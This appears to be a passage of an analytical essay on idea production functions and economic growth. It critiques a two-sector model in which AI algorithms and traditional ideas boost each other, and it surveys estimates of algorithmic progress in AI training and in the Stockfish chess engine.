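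How this affects β for traditional ideas depends on what each patent adds. If every patent raises productivity by the same percentage, a constant number of patents per unit of effort implies β = 0. If every patent adds the same absolute amount to the stock, it implies β = 1. In either case, a rising number of patents per unit of effort would imply a lower β.

β = 0 is hard to believe. Research spending in Fort and colleagues' own data roughly tripled, so the growth of ideas should have tripled with it. If ideas had added 1.5% a year at the start, they would have added 4.5% by the end, and something else would have had to take away three percentage points of growth every year. Bui (2025), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a set of slides on the article of the same name, summarises a reply by Bloom and colleagues that makes the same point. Research effort doubles every 10 to 15 years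 in their data, so ordinary measurement error cannot rescue constant research productivity. The true growth rate would itself have to double every 10 to 15 years.

β = 1 is more plausible, and it makes the two studies fairly easy to reconcile. The stock of ideas then grows as fast as research effort in the long run, about 4.3% a year since the 1930s on Bloom and colleagues' figures. If each 1% rise in the stock raises output by 0.35%, productivity grows 1.5% a year, about as it did. A model with β = 1 and σ = 0.35 predicts the same long-run growth as one with β = 2.9 and σ = 1. Researchers find as many ideas as before, but a given number of them is a smaller addition to a larger stock. What a modeller must not do is take β = 1 from the patent data and keep σ at 1, which would nearly triple long-run growth.

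Fort and colleagues prefer another explanation. In their data, firms' own patents still predict steady growth, while factors common to all firms predict less growth than before, especially after 2002. If this drag from common factors lowered growth by 0.5 percentage points a year, ideas would have grown 2% a year rather than 1.5%, and β for traditional ideas would be about 2.2 instead of 2.9. That revision is meaningful but modest, and the gap between effort and growth was already wide before 2002. Fort and colleagues also allow that the drag may partly reflect weaker spillovers from other firms' ideas, in which case part of it belongs in the idea production function.

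The distinction matters for AI. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* argues that millions of artificial researchers might not bring a productivity boom if the trouble lies in how ideas spread through the economy. It suggests slower diffusion from leading firms, demographic change and political protection of large companies as possible causes. But patents cover only some ideas, and Fort and colleagues acknowledge that the ideas firms don't patent could matter more for growth and be getting harder to find.

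Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, reach a similar result without using patents. In US manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, the effect of research on productivity rose sharply, but research also became obsolete faster. A constant rate of obsolescence would not change the long-run estimate of β, but a rising rate would lower it, because more and more research would go into replacing knowledge that had lost its value. Under Bloom and colleagues' method, this would appear as ideas becoming harder to find.

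### Worse organisation or weaker researchers

A fall in research productivity might also come from the constant c. Klüppel and Knott, in *Are ideas being fished out?* (2023), find that US firms with more knowledge produce more new knowledge, and that the highest research productivity achieved by any firm has risen over time. If good ideas were running out, that maximum should have fallen. But average research productivity still declined after they accounted for knowledge and research labour, so they suspect poor organisation.

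If Klüppel and Knott's slightly negative β held for the whole economy, c would have had to fall by more than 5% a year, or more than 40-fold in all, to produce the decline since the 1930s. It is hard to imagine research organisation getting that much worse. A firm's β may differ from the economy's, since a firm's knowledge can help its own researchers while leaving less for its rivals to discover. But if Klüppel and Knott are right about the economy too, stopping the fall in c would be enough to keep growth going, or even speed it up, without any more researchers.

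A third possibility is that the average researcher has become less able. Fort and colleagues summarise a 2024 paper by Ekerdt and Wu, in which aggregate research productivity falls because people increasingly choose research over production work. If the most gifted researchers already do research, each new wave of recruits lowers the average ability. The decline is temporary, because the share of people in research can't rise forever.

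If the average ability of researchers has fallen, true research effort has grown more slowly than the number of researchers. For example, if effort appeared to grow 4.3% a year but average ability fell by 1% a year, true effort grew only 3.3%. With productivity growth of 1.5%, β would then be 2.2 rather than 2.9. Once ability stopped falling, population growth of 1% a year would support idea growth of about 0.45%, instead of 0.35%.

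Bloom and colleagues count researchers in proportion to their wages, which should remove some of this effect. A less able researcher who earns half as much counts as half a researcher. The correction works only as well as pay reflects ability, and pay probably reflects ability better in the chip industry than in a university department with fixed salary scales.

### New product lines

Perhaps research gets harder within each product line, but people keep opening new ones. Electricity, the combustion engine and the semiconductor all followed steam power. Someone who studied only steam engines would miss these new lines and conclude that ideas were running out.

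Bloom and colleagues first answer this objection with economy-wide figures, which include every new product line. If all growth came from new lines and inventing them were no harder than before, a 23-fold rise in research effort should have raised growth 23-fold, but it didn't. Ang and Madsen raise a subtler version of the objection, that research effort per product may never have risen much. The studies of single products were meant to test this. Research effort on corn seed alone rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, without any comparable rise in yield growth.

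The β of 3.1 for traditional ideas could be an average of two very different kinds of research. All the additional researchers might have gone into improving existing products, while a constant number invented new ones at a constant rate. β would then be high for improvements and zero for new product lines. Growth could continue indefinitely with no increase in effort on new lines, so long-run forecasts based on 3.1 would be much too pessimistic. Bloom and colleagues consider this unlikely, because they know of no growth model in which the population rises and inventing new products stays as easy as ever, but the number of people who choose to do it doesn't increase.

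## A model with one sector for algorithms and one for traditional ideas

A two-sector model needs a β for each sector and an assumption about how much progress in one sector helps researchers in the other. Almeida and colleagues assume that each sector's stock of knowledge multiplies the effective number of researchers in the other, so better algorithms help a chemist do more work, and better physics and mathematics do the same for a programmer. Almeida and colleagues want to know whether AI could sustain growth once the population stops rising, or even make it explosive, which they define as world output growing by 30% a year or more.

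### Two equations that feed each other

In the notation used so far, the model is:

growth rate of A = (S × R_A)^λ_A × A^(−β_A)

growth rate of S = (A × R_S)^λ_S × S^(−β_S)

These are the two idea production functions from before, with the constants set to 1 and each sector's research effort multiplied by the other sector's stock. R_A and R_S are now numbers of researchers. If S doubles, a thousand researchers on traditional ideas do the work that two thousand did before. AI helps people in this model but never replaces them, because no traditional ideas appear when R_A is zero, however large S is.

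Write g_A and g_S for the growth rates of the two stocks, and suppose the number of researchers grows at the same rate n in both sectors. On a balanced growth path, rising effort offsets rising difficulty in both sectors:

λ_A × (g_S + n) = β_A × g_A

λ_S × (g_A + n) = β_S × g_S

Dividing by β brings in the returns to research, r = λ/β, and gives two steady-state lines:

g_A = r_A × (g_S + n)

g_S = r_S × (g_A + n)

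On a graph with g_S along the bottom and g_A up the side, the first line has slope r_A and the second has slope 1/r_S. Growth in A slows whenever g_A is above the first line and picks up whenever it is below. Growth in S slows to the right of the second line and picks up to the left of it. Both rates are constant only where the lines cross:

g_A = r_A × (1 + r_S) × n / (1 − r_A × r_S)

g_S = r_S × (1 + r_A) × n / (1 − r_A × r_S)

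With positive β's and a growing number of researchers, the lines cross at positive growth rates only if r_A × r_S is below 1, or equivalently if β_A × β_S is greater than λ_A × λ_S. If something raises growth in S by one percentage point, growth in A rises by r_A points, which raises growth in S again by r_A × r_S points. If that product is 0.5, the further increases in S are half a point, a quarter, an eighth and so on, which add up to one more point. If the product is 1 or more, the increases never shrink and no balanced growth path exists.

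Almeida and colleagues derive the same condition more formally, from the behaviour of the equations near the crossing point. They also write that growth settles down when both β's are negative. This is backwards, because a negative β means that research gets easier as the stock grows, and growth is explosive in their own scenarios with two negative β's.

### The first scenario, worked by hand

For traditional ideas, Almeida and colleagues use the β of 3.1 that Bloom and co-authors estimated for the whole US economy, and for algorithms they use the 0.4 for the semiconductor industry. They set λ to 0.8 in both sectors and let the number of researchers grow 1% a year. Then:

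r_A = 0.8/3.1 = 0.258

r_S = 0.8/0.4 = 2

r_A × r_S = 0.516

g_A = 0.258 × 3 × 1% / 0.484 = 1.6%

g_S = 2 × 1.258 × 1% / 0.484 = 5.2%

Most of the growth in traditional ideas comes from the link between the sectors. Without it, A would grow 0.26% a year and S would grow 2%. When S grows 2% and the number of researchers grows 1%, effective effort on traditional ideas grows 3% a year, so A grows 0.77%. Effective effort on algorithms then grows 1.77% instead of 1%, so S grows 3.5%. Each further round adds less, and the rates converge to 1.6% for A and 5.2% for S.

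An economy approaches these rates slowly. Once the two growth rates are in their long-run proportion, with S growing 3.25 times as fast as A, a small gap between actual and long-run growth takes about 87 years to halve. If the number of researchers grew 0.5% a year instead of 1%, halving the gap would take about 173 years. The steady state is therefore a poor guide to the next few decades, even if every parameter is right.

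### How easy do algorithms have to be?

Changing β_S alone, with everything else as in the first scenario, gives these long-run growth rates:

| β_S | Growth of traditional ideas | Growth of algorithms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.1 | 0.35% | 0.35% |
| 1 | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| 0.4 | 1.6% | 5.2% |
| 0.3 | 3.0% | 10.8% |
| 0.25 | 6.2% | 23% |
| 0.2 | No steady state | No steady state |

If algorithms were as hard to find as everything else, a separate sector for them would make very little difference. Lowering β_S from 3.1 to 1 raises growth in traditional ideas by only a quarter of a percentage point, while lowering it from 0.3 to 0.25 doubles that growth. Growth rises so steeply at low values because the denominator, 1 − r_A × r_S, gets close to zero as β_S falls towards 0.206. Below that value, the lines no longer cross at positive growth rates.

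This is awkward because the two β's for semiconductors fall on opposite sides of that value. Almeida and colleagues use 0.4, which is based on the industry's productivity. Growth is explosive with 0.2, which is based on transistors per chip.

The explosion is very slow, however. Suppose β_S is 0.2, and traditional ideas start out growing 2% a year and algorithms 7.8%, the ratio this version of the model tends towards. Growth in A then takes about 80 years to reach 4%, and the equations reach infinity after about 380 years. If the number of researchers stayed constant, reaching infinity would take 2,500 years.

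A small change in the other β removes the explosion. If it is 3.4, as in the working version of the study by Bloom and colleagues, rather than 3.1, and β_S stays at 0.2, the model again has a steady state, in which traditional ideas grow 20% a year and algorithms 84%. Nobody can measure β precisely enough to choose between these cases, so near the threshold, whether the model has a steady state matters much less than how fast growth changes over the next century.

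### The choice of λ

Almeida and colleagues combine β's that assume λ = 1 with a λ of 0.8, which lowers r by a fifth in both sectors. With λ at 1 throughout, the first scenario becomes:

r_A = 0.323, r_S = 2.5, r_A × r_S = 0.806

g_A = 0.323 × 3.5 × 1% / 0.194 = 5.8%

g_S = 2.5 × 1.323 × 1% / 0.194 = 17%

Reducing λ by a fifth therefore cuts long-run growth in both stocks by about 70% and raises the threshold for β_S from 0.206 to 0.32. With β_S at 0.2 and traditional ideas starting at 2% growth, the explosion comes after about 95 years instead of 380.

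A λ of 0.8 may well be more realistic than 1, since researchers do duplicate each other's work, but using it also requires re-estimating the β's. When Bloom and colleagues tried λ = 3/4, the measured fall in research productivity shrank from about 5% a year to 4.1% for the whole economy, and from 6.8% to 5.1% for chips. The β's shrink roughly in line with λ, so the ratio between λ and each β hardly changes. Long-run growth in this model depends only on those ratios and on n, so it comes to about 5.8% and 17% whichever λ is used, provided the β's are re-estimated to match.

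These rates look too high. US productivity has grown about 1.5% a year since the 1930s, while research effort grew by more than 4% a year, rather than 1%. With effort growing that fast, traditional ideas in the consistent version of the model would grow about 25% a year in the long run. The lower λ brings the results closer to the historical record, but only by offsetting a problem with the strength of the links between the sectors.

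### A shrinking population

In their second scenario, Almeida and colleagues change only the sign of n, so the number of researchers falls 1% a year. The formulas then give −1.6% for traditional ideas and −5.2% for algorithms, which they report as the long-run growth rates. They conclude that population remains central to growth even when AI helps with research.

The equations cannot produce this result, because the right-hand side of each one multiplies positive numbers, so the growth rate is always positive. Having fewer researchers slows the discovery of new ideas but does not erase old ones. The lines cross at −1.6% and −5.2%, but an economy in which both stocks are growing can never reach that point, because its growth rates would first have to pass through zero. Even if an economy could start near that point, it would move away from it.

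What happens instead is that growth fades. Suppose the economy is on the first scenario's balanced growth path when the number of researchers starts to fall by 1% a year:

| Years after the decline begins | Growth of traditional ideas | Growth of algorithms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.6% | 5.2% |
| 50 | 0.8% | 2.6% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 200 | 0.2% | 0.6% |

The stock of traditional ideas levels off at four times its original size, and the stock of algorithms at about 90 times. This agrees with a result by Charles Jones that Almeida and colleagues cite. In his model, the stock of knowledge approaches a finite value as the population shrinks, and if the population fell 1% a year, world economic growth would drop to zero in 85 to 250 years.

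The difference between the two outcomes matters greatly for policy. Technology that levels off leaves each remaining person with everything their ancestors knew. If algorithms really shrank by 5.2% a year, people would lose half of them every 13 years. The model doesn't include such losses, though it could with an added term for knowledge that becomes obsolete or disappears with the people who held it.

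The main conclusion still holds after the correction. With positive β's and r_A × r_S below 1, a falling number of researchers eventually ends growth, and AI only delays that end. AI might also speed up the decline in researchers. Almeida and colleagues mention work in which automation leads people to postpone having children. They also mention a model by two of them in which automation can either raise or lower fertility, depending on how much it raises the relative price of work that still needs people.

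### When algorithms make more algorithms easier

The remaining three scenarios use negative β's. In the third, β_S is −0.4, β_A is still 3.1 and the number of researchers falls 1% a year. The steady-state lines cross at about 0.2% growth for traditional ideas and 1.7% for algorithms, but this steady state is unstable. Only one path leads to it, and Almeida and colleagues note that an economy would start on that path only by chance. They describe growth off that path as explosive.

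The growth rate of algorithms, g_S, rises when 0.4 × g_S + 0.8 × g_A is greater than 0.8%, where g_A is the growth rate of traditional ideas and 0.8% is the drag from the falling number of researchers. If algorithms start out growing more than 2% a year, this condition holds even without growth in traditional ideas, and growth explodes. If both stocks start out growing slowly enough, the drag from losing researchers outweighs their contribution and growth falls to zero. Whether an economy with a shrinking population escapes stagnation therefore depends on how fast algorithms are improving when the decline begins.

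The fourth and fifth scenarios set β_A to −1 and β_S to −2, first with the number of researchers growing 1% a year and then with it falling 1% a year. In the fourth, growth explodes quickly from any starting point. If both stocks start out growing 2% a year, the solution becomes infinite in less than 23 years. Almeida and colleagues give this scenario the same steady state as the first, but the formulas give growth rates of −0.7% and −0.1%, which no economy can reach. The fifth scenario has a threshold, as the third does, so growth explodes if it starts at 2% but fades if it starts low enough.

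No estimate for a whole economy is close to these values. The most optimistic figure from Klüppel and Knott corresponds to a β of about −0.24, and it describes firms. The two scenarios show what a negative β would do, but they are of little help in predicting what to expect.

### Projections for the United States

Almeida and colleagues then replace the constant n with US Census projections of population growth up to 2100. They do this in two ways, which give very different results.

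The first way puts each year's population growth into the steady-state formulas. With the parameters of the first scenario, growth in algorithms falls from nearly 3% a year to −0.5% by the end of the century, and growth in traditional ideas falls from 0.8% to around −0.1%. The text gives a fall in population growth from 0.5% to −1.0%, but the results fit only a fall to −0.1%. This method treats each year's population growth rate as if it had held for centuries, although the model takes generations to adjust. The negative rates at the end of the century have the same fault as those in the second scenario.

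The second way follows the equations year by year. Growth surges for about ten years, much more strongly in algorithms than in traditional ideas, and then goes into a long decline. By the end of the century, traditional ideas grow 2.6% a year and algorithms 9.0%. The surge is the only explosive growth that Almeida and colleagues consider possible for reasonable parameters, and they expect it to be brief.

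The burst probably doesn't mean anything. The simulation starts with A and S in the ratio 32.1 to 0.81, which comes from European patent data on 409 firms that had applied for AI patents. On average, these firms held 32.1 patents in information and communication technology and 0.81 in AI, so the starting stock of "traditional ideas" consists of computing patents. The equations have no constant c to set the units, so the starting stocks also determine the starting growth rates. With one unit of researchers in each sector, algorithms initially grow at about 1,700% a year and traditional ideas at 0.002%.

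The growth rates for 2100 mostly result from that initial burst. If the number of researchers stays constant after a very large burst, growth in A falls roughly as 2/t and growth in S as 6.5/t, where t is the number of years since the burst and a value of 0.02 means 2% a year. After 75 years this gives 2.7% and 8.7%, close to the reported figures, even though this calculation uses no population projection. If there is no burst and growth starts at 2% in traditional ideas and 6.5% in algorithms, the rates after 75 years with a constant number of researchers are 1.1% and 3.7%.

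A second calibration uses β_A = 0.2, β_S = 0.14 and λ = 0.1 in both sectors, based on surveys of earlier estimates and on the same European patent data. Both kinds of idea look far easier to find than before. But if the number of researchers grows 1% a year, traditional ideas grow 1.3% a year in the long run, less than in the first scenario, and algorithms grow 1.7%. This is because of crowding. At λ = 0.1, doubling the number of researchers produces only 7% more ideas, so r is 0.5 for traditional ideas and 0.71 for algorithms.

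With the Census projections, long-run growth in this version falls from 0.8% to −0.2% for algorithms and from 0.7% to −0.1% for traditional ideas. The burst is smaller than in the first calibration but lasts longer. If the year-by-year simulation starts from the same patent ratio and one unit of researchers in each sector, traditional ideas are still growing more than 10% a year after 75 years, well above their long-run rate.

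### Two other ways to include AI

Almeida and colleagues present the two-sector model between two others. In the first of these, algorithms change the crowding parameter itself. AI lets researchers test ideas in parallel and drop dead ends early, so λ rises in proportion to the logarithm of S:

growth rate of A = R^(k × ln S) × A^(−β_A)

The constant k measures how much AI helps. The model takes the growth rate of S as given, with no research going into it. If S and the number of researchers both grow steadily, the growth rate of A rises without limit but never becomes infinite in finite time. If the number of researchers is constant, the growth rate of A settles at k × ln R × g_S / β_A. The printed formula has β_A in the numerator and k in the denominator, apparently because two symbols were swapped a line earlier. That version would mean that ideas accumulate faster the harder they are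 to find. A weakness of the model itself is that λ eventually passes 1 and keeps rising without limit, so each extra researcher makes all the others more productive.

In the other model, AI helps researchers use old knowledge. The difficulty parameter for traditional ideas is no longer constant but falls as algorithms accumulate relative to other ideas:

β_A = 1 − ln(c + S/A)

Here c is an arbitrary constant, set to zero. If S is small, β_A is large and growth in A is hard to sustain. If S reaches about 2.7 times A, β_A is zero, and constant research effort produces constant growth. But faster growth in A lowers the ratio S/A, which raises β_A. In the long run the two stocks grow at the same rate, so AI can't cause runaway growth in this model.

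The growth rates for this last model are harder to accept. Almeida and colleagues report long-run growth of close to 15% a year at the start of the century and nearly −3% at the end. In this version, traditional ideas don't contribute to producing algorithms, so the long-run growth rate of algorithms is λ_S/β_S times that of researchers. With the paper's values of λ_S = 0.1 and β_S = 0.14 and population growth of 0.5%, algorithms grow at 0.36% a year, and traditional ideas have to grow at the same rate.

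### Do the assumptions fit algorithms?

The β for algorithms comes from the semiconductor industry. Shrinking a transistor requires lasers, chemicals and very expensive factories that aren't needed to improve a sorting program, though semiconductor research may resemble algorithm research in some ways, since demand for both has grown quickly and both improve computing. Strictly speaking, the first scenario models chip designs multiplying researchers. Existing estimates from software, such as chess programs, would be a better basis.

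More depends on the assumption that each stock multiplies researchers one for one. Suppose that doubling S made researchers on traditional ideas only 41% more productive, as it would if S entered their equation as the square root of S. The next table compares this and two weaker links with the first scenario:

| Links between the sectors | Growth of traditional ideas | Growth of algorithms |
| --- | --- | --- |
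| Both one for one | 1.6% | 5.2% |
| Algorithms help as their square root, traditional ideas one for one | 0.7% | 3.4% |
| Algorithms help one for one, traditional ideas not at all | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| None | 0.26% | 2.0% |

Unless each sector helps the other, there is no loop, and growth cannot explode for any positive β_S. The link from traditional ideas to algorithms gets less attention and is probably the weaker of the two. It requires that doubling all other knowledge, including corn breeding and steelmaking, doubles the output of people who write algorithms. Some traditional ideas certainly help them, especially in mathematics and physics, but most don't.

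The link in the other direction, from S to traditional ideas, cannot be one for one if S means the efficiency of AI training. By the GPT-2 measure described earlier, that efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. With λ at 0.8, a one-for-one link would have raised the growth rate of traditional ideas about 190-fold, before allowing for how much harder this growth would have made it to find further ideas, and no such increase occurred. Either S has to be an index that rises far more slowly than training efficiency, in which case its β is higher, or its effect on other research is much weaker than one for one.

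Using a β of 3.1 in this model also risks counting the contribution of algorithms twice. That estimate compares growth in ideas with growth in the number of researchers, without a separate multiplier for algorithms. If algorithms were already making those researchers more productive, true research effort grew faster than the number of researchers, and ideas must have been harder to find than a β of 3.1 implies. In the earlier illustration with λ = 1, research effort grew 4% a year and ideas 1.3%. If algorithms had also been growing 5% a year and multiplying that effort, true research effort would have grown 9% a year, and β_A would be 6.9. With that value, λ at 1 and β_S still at 0.4, long-run growth is 0.8% for traditional ideas and 4.5% for algorithms, instead of 5.8% and 17%. This correction is larger than the one for λ and works in the opposite direction.

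The exponent λ also appears in these equations as a measure of both how much researchers get in each other's way and how much the other sector's ideas help them. In the second calibration, where λ is 0.1, doubling the stock of algorithms raises the flow of traditional ideas by only 7%. That figure follows from evidence about crowding among human researchers, not from an estimate of how much algorithms help. A better model would use a separate parameter for AI's help.

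Two large omissions make the model more likely to predict slow growth. It has no computing hardware, so researchers on algorithms never gain from having more computers for experiments. It also has no sector that produces goods, so a richer economy cannot pay for more research. Almeida and colleagues acknowledge the second omission and suggest adding households and physical capital. Without production, the model gives growth rates only for ideas, so it cannot be used to test directly for growth in world output of 30% a year.

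### Is an explosion imminent?

Almeida and colleagues conclude that an explosion would need "very specific and perhaps unlikely combinations of parameter values" and is therefore not imminent. A research summary on the OECD's AI website, *Will artificial intelligence cause an economic growth explosion?*, omits "perhaps" and calls the combinations very unlikely. The more cautious wording is better because, with λ at 0.8, switching from one published value for semiconductors to another moves the model past the threshold.

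The model supports the paper's claim that an explosion is not imminent more strongly than the paper's own scenarios suggest. In the case most favourable to an explosion without a negative β (β_S = 0, λ = 1 and β_A = 3.1), the explosion is still around 41 years away if traditional ideas start out growing 2% a year and algorithms about 8%. For it to happen much sooner, a β must be negative, or algorithms must already be improving far faster and pass the full gain on to all other research.

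Naudé, one of the three authors, has kept to this view. *To Infinity and Beyond!* (Naudé, 2026) calls it "highly conditional" whether AI can reverse the slowdown in growth by boosting innovation. The conditions are that research productivity stays constant and that researchers do not run out of good ideas. These conditions are reasonable for a model with a single stock of ideas, but growth can accelerate under weaker conditions in the two-sector model. With β_S at 0.2 and β_A at 3.1, both kinds of idea get harder to find, but growth still accelerates because each stock adds to the effective research effort in the other sector.

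The conclusion also applies only to AI that assists people. Almeida and colleagues, writing in January 2024, set aside AI that could replace human labour altogether as science fiction. In their equations, the number of researchers depends on the population in the long run, so population growth strongly influences every result. If AI systems could count as researchers, R_S would rise with the supply of computers and the quality of algorithms, and the condition β_A × β_S > λ_A × λ_S would no longer be enough to keep growth stable.

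## Whether algorithms have been easier to find than other ideas

Almeida and colleagues took their β for algorithms from the semiconductor industry, but there is also direct evidence on algorithms. Nearly all of it concerns algorithms that people found. Most studies measure only how fast algorithms have improved, and far fewer also measure the effort that went into improving them.

### Textbook algorithms

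Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, traced 113 families of algorithms through 57 textbooks and more than 1,100 research papers. A family consists of algorithms that solve the same problem, such as sorting a list by comparing its items. Sherry and Thompson considered only algorithms that give exact answers, and counted a new one as an improvement if its worst-case number of steps grows more slowly with the size of the problem.

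Just under half of the families hardly improved, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average. One of the most improved families builds optimal binary search trees, which are structures for looking up items quickly. The number of steps in the obvious method grows exponentially with the number of items. In 1971 Donald Knuth published a method that takes roughly n² steps for n items, and in the same year Hu and Tucker published one that takes roughly n × log₂ n. For 1,000 items, Knuth's method takes about a million steps and Hu and Tucker's about 10,000.

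Whether algorithms improved faster than computer chips depends on the size of the problem:

| Size of the problem | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

All three rows reflect the same discoveries, and they differ because a better algorithm usually saves more on a bigger problem. The fast Fourier transform cuts computation by a factor of about 50,000 with a million data points but only about 100 with a thousand. So measured progress speeds up if people apply an old algorithm to bigger problems, even if nobody has discovered anything new. The median algorithm family improved faster than hardware only for problems with more than a trillion items.

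An algorithm that saves steps in theory can be useless in practice. For example, nobody runs the 1990 Coppersmith–Winograd method of multiplying matrices, because its overhead is so large. Sherry and Thompson checked for this problem by counting the actual steps in 65% of the algorithm families, and found that such cases are rare.

Progress on these problems has slowed. In the 1970s computer scientists improved 34% of the known families, and the share fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some algorithms may already be the best possible, or that researchers may have already made the easy improvements or turned to approximate methods. The first explanation probably matters a lot, because the keynote talk *Algorithm Improvement* (2022) reports that nearly two thirds of the problems already have algorithms whose number of steps grows as slowly as is mathematically possible.

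No constant β fits a family like that. Research on it can be productive for decades and then achieve almost nothing, because only small savings remain. The total stock of algorithms can keep growing only if people work on the remaining third or find procedures for new problems. Sherry and Thompson did not measure research effort, so β cannot be estimated from their data for the other families either. Their data show that very fast progress is unusual among algorithms. The belief that algorithms in general improve quickly comes much more from AI.

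### Rates of progress in AI training

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, studied about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted an equation that predicts a model's performance from its size, the amount of text it learned from and the year. They counted the effect of the year, for a given size and amount of text, as algorithmic progress. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of 2.7 a year, which later writers usually round to 3.

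At this rate, AI training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They removed inventions from a modern model, retrained it and measured how much more computation it needed. In small training runs, the inventions they tested account for a factor of less than 10. Others they found in the literature account for another factor of less than 10. This leaves a factor of at least 220 unexplained.

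Much of the missing gain appears only in large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, the older networks that process text one word at a time. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient with 10¹⁵ calculations, and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as many calculations. They put the gain at about 77-fold at the scale of the largest models of 2017. A better balance between a model's size and the amount of its training data also helps more as training runs grow. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had credited the transformer with only about a fifth of nine years' progress, but they warned that this might be too low if the design also made it easier to use more computation.

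One invention from 2017 can therefore raise measured efficiency for years, as long as companies keep training bigger models. The table of textbook algorithms shows the same effect. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the results as progress of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the scale of the leading models. The second number is much less certain, because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ calculations and the leading models used about 100,000 times as many.

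Other estimates are higher. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) tried to cover all stages of training. Cunningham and colleagues report the study's result as 3.5-fold a year, while Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Ho, 2026) lists it as 3-fold, with an interval from 2 to 40. Ho's own best guess is 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. His guess includes post-training, in which a model that has already learned to predict text practises solving problems and following instructions.

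The highest estimate, 16-fold to 60-fold a year, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from AI. It is based on models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given ability with less computation than any earlier model. Near the low end, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) finds only 1.6-fold when the model's size and data stay the same.

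| Estimate | What it covers | Gain in efficiency per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Inventions tested at small scale | 1.5-fold |
| Gundlach | Training with fixed data and model size | 1.6-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Inventions at the scale of leading models | 2.5-fold |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Learning to predict text | 3-fold |
| Whitfill and co-authors | All stages of training | 3-fold to 3.5-fold |
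| Ho | All stages of training, including better data | 10-fold |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models | 16-fold to 60-fold |

### Why the rates differ

A large part of the difference comes from data. Ho points out that the language models GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart. If training efficiency had grown 10-fold a year, it would have risen about a million-fold in that time, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. He thinks better training data explain much of the gain, and improvements whose benefits grow with scale explain much of the rest.

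Some of the gain from data comes from how researchers count computation. In distillation, a small model learns from the output of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and needed 3% of the computation to train. Researchers usually count only the small model's training, so efficiency seems to rise more than 30-fold, although someone had to train the large model first.

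Only some improvements in data belong in the algorithm stock, S. A program that removes useless web pages from the training text is an algorithm, so it belongs, but a set of answers that a company pays experts to write is closer to a raw material. The 10-fold rate may be right as a measure of how fast AI is getting cheaper to train, but it is too high for the growth of S.

Small samples add a lot of noise to estimates of algorithmic progress. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training computation. Extending that one comparison over a year would give an implausible 244-million-fold gain in efficiency. Many of the trend lines behind the higher estimates are also based on only a handful of models.

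Catching up with an earlier model is also easier than building a better one. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates progress that all developers share from techniques that only one company has. Over the period it covers, shared progress had the same effect as using about 7.5 times as much computation. The computation used for the top models rose nearly 5,000-fold, so algorithms contributed only modestly to the best performance. They contributed much more to small models that match older, larger ones, and the MIRI estimate mainly measures progress in building these small models.

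*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) is the newest compilation of rates. It uses 3.22-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.54 to 6.75. This is the yearly fall in the price of using openly available models that reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, after dividing out the improvement in chips. Chips supplied about 1.3 times as much computation per dollar each year. The rate therefore describes the cost of running models rather than training them.

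Estimates that AI efficiency improves about threefold a year are common. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6, from a 2024 study. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, quotes a guess of about 4 by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and two estimates near 3. One of those two concerns the computation for training and the other the price of use, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Threefold a year is a reasonable working figure for AI efficiency as a whole, but the figure for new algorithms alone is probably between 1.5-fold and 2.5-fold.

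### The case of a chess program

Estimating the returns to research, r, requires records of both progress and effort. Few fields have good ones, but Erdil and colleagues found them for the chess program Stockfish, covering 2013 to 2024.

They measured progress through Elo ratings, which score a chess player's strength. Giving Stockfish more computing time also raises its rating, and the relation between the two lets them convert rating points into efficiency:

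gain in efficiency = e^(gain in Elo points / 143)

A version that plays 99 points better on the same computer therefore counts as twice as efficient. Stockfish's efficiency grew 55% a year by this measure.

They measured effort by the number of tests that developers ran each day on Fishtest, a shared platform for checking whether a proposed change improves the program. That number grew 23% a year. Dividing 55 by 23 gives an r of about 2.4, but this simple method assumes that Stockfish was on a balanced growth path.

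Erdil and colleagues then dropped that assumption. They fitted the idea production function to 255 measurements of efficiency, looking for the λ and β that made the whole history most likely. Their version of the equation allows for luck and for sudden jumps, such as the one in 2020 when Stockfish began to use a small neural network to judge positions. The best fit was:

λ = 0.39, β = 0.48, r = 0.83

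This answer is only about a third of the first because the simple method treats temporarily fast growth as if it could last. With these values, increasing the number of tests by 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only 19% a year, but Stockfish's efficiency was growing by 55%. Each year, that growth made further progress about 26% harder, while the extra tests made up for only about 9%, so progress should have been slowing by about a sixth each year.

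The standard error of r is 0.15, so the true value could easily be 1. The number of tests also leaves out the time developers spend thinking, and developers may run more tests when they happen to have good ideas. Even so, the chess data are better than the data for the whole economy. The hypothesis that effort has no effect on progress fits the chess data significantly worse (p = 0.004).

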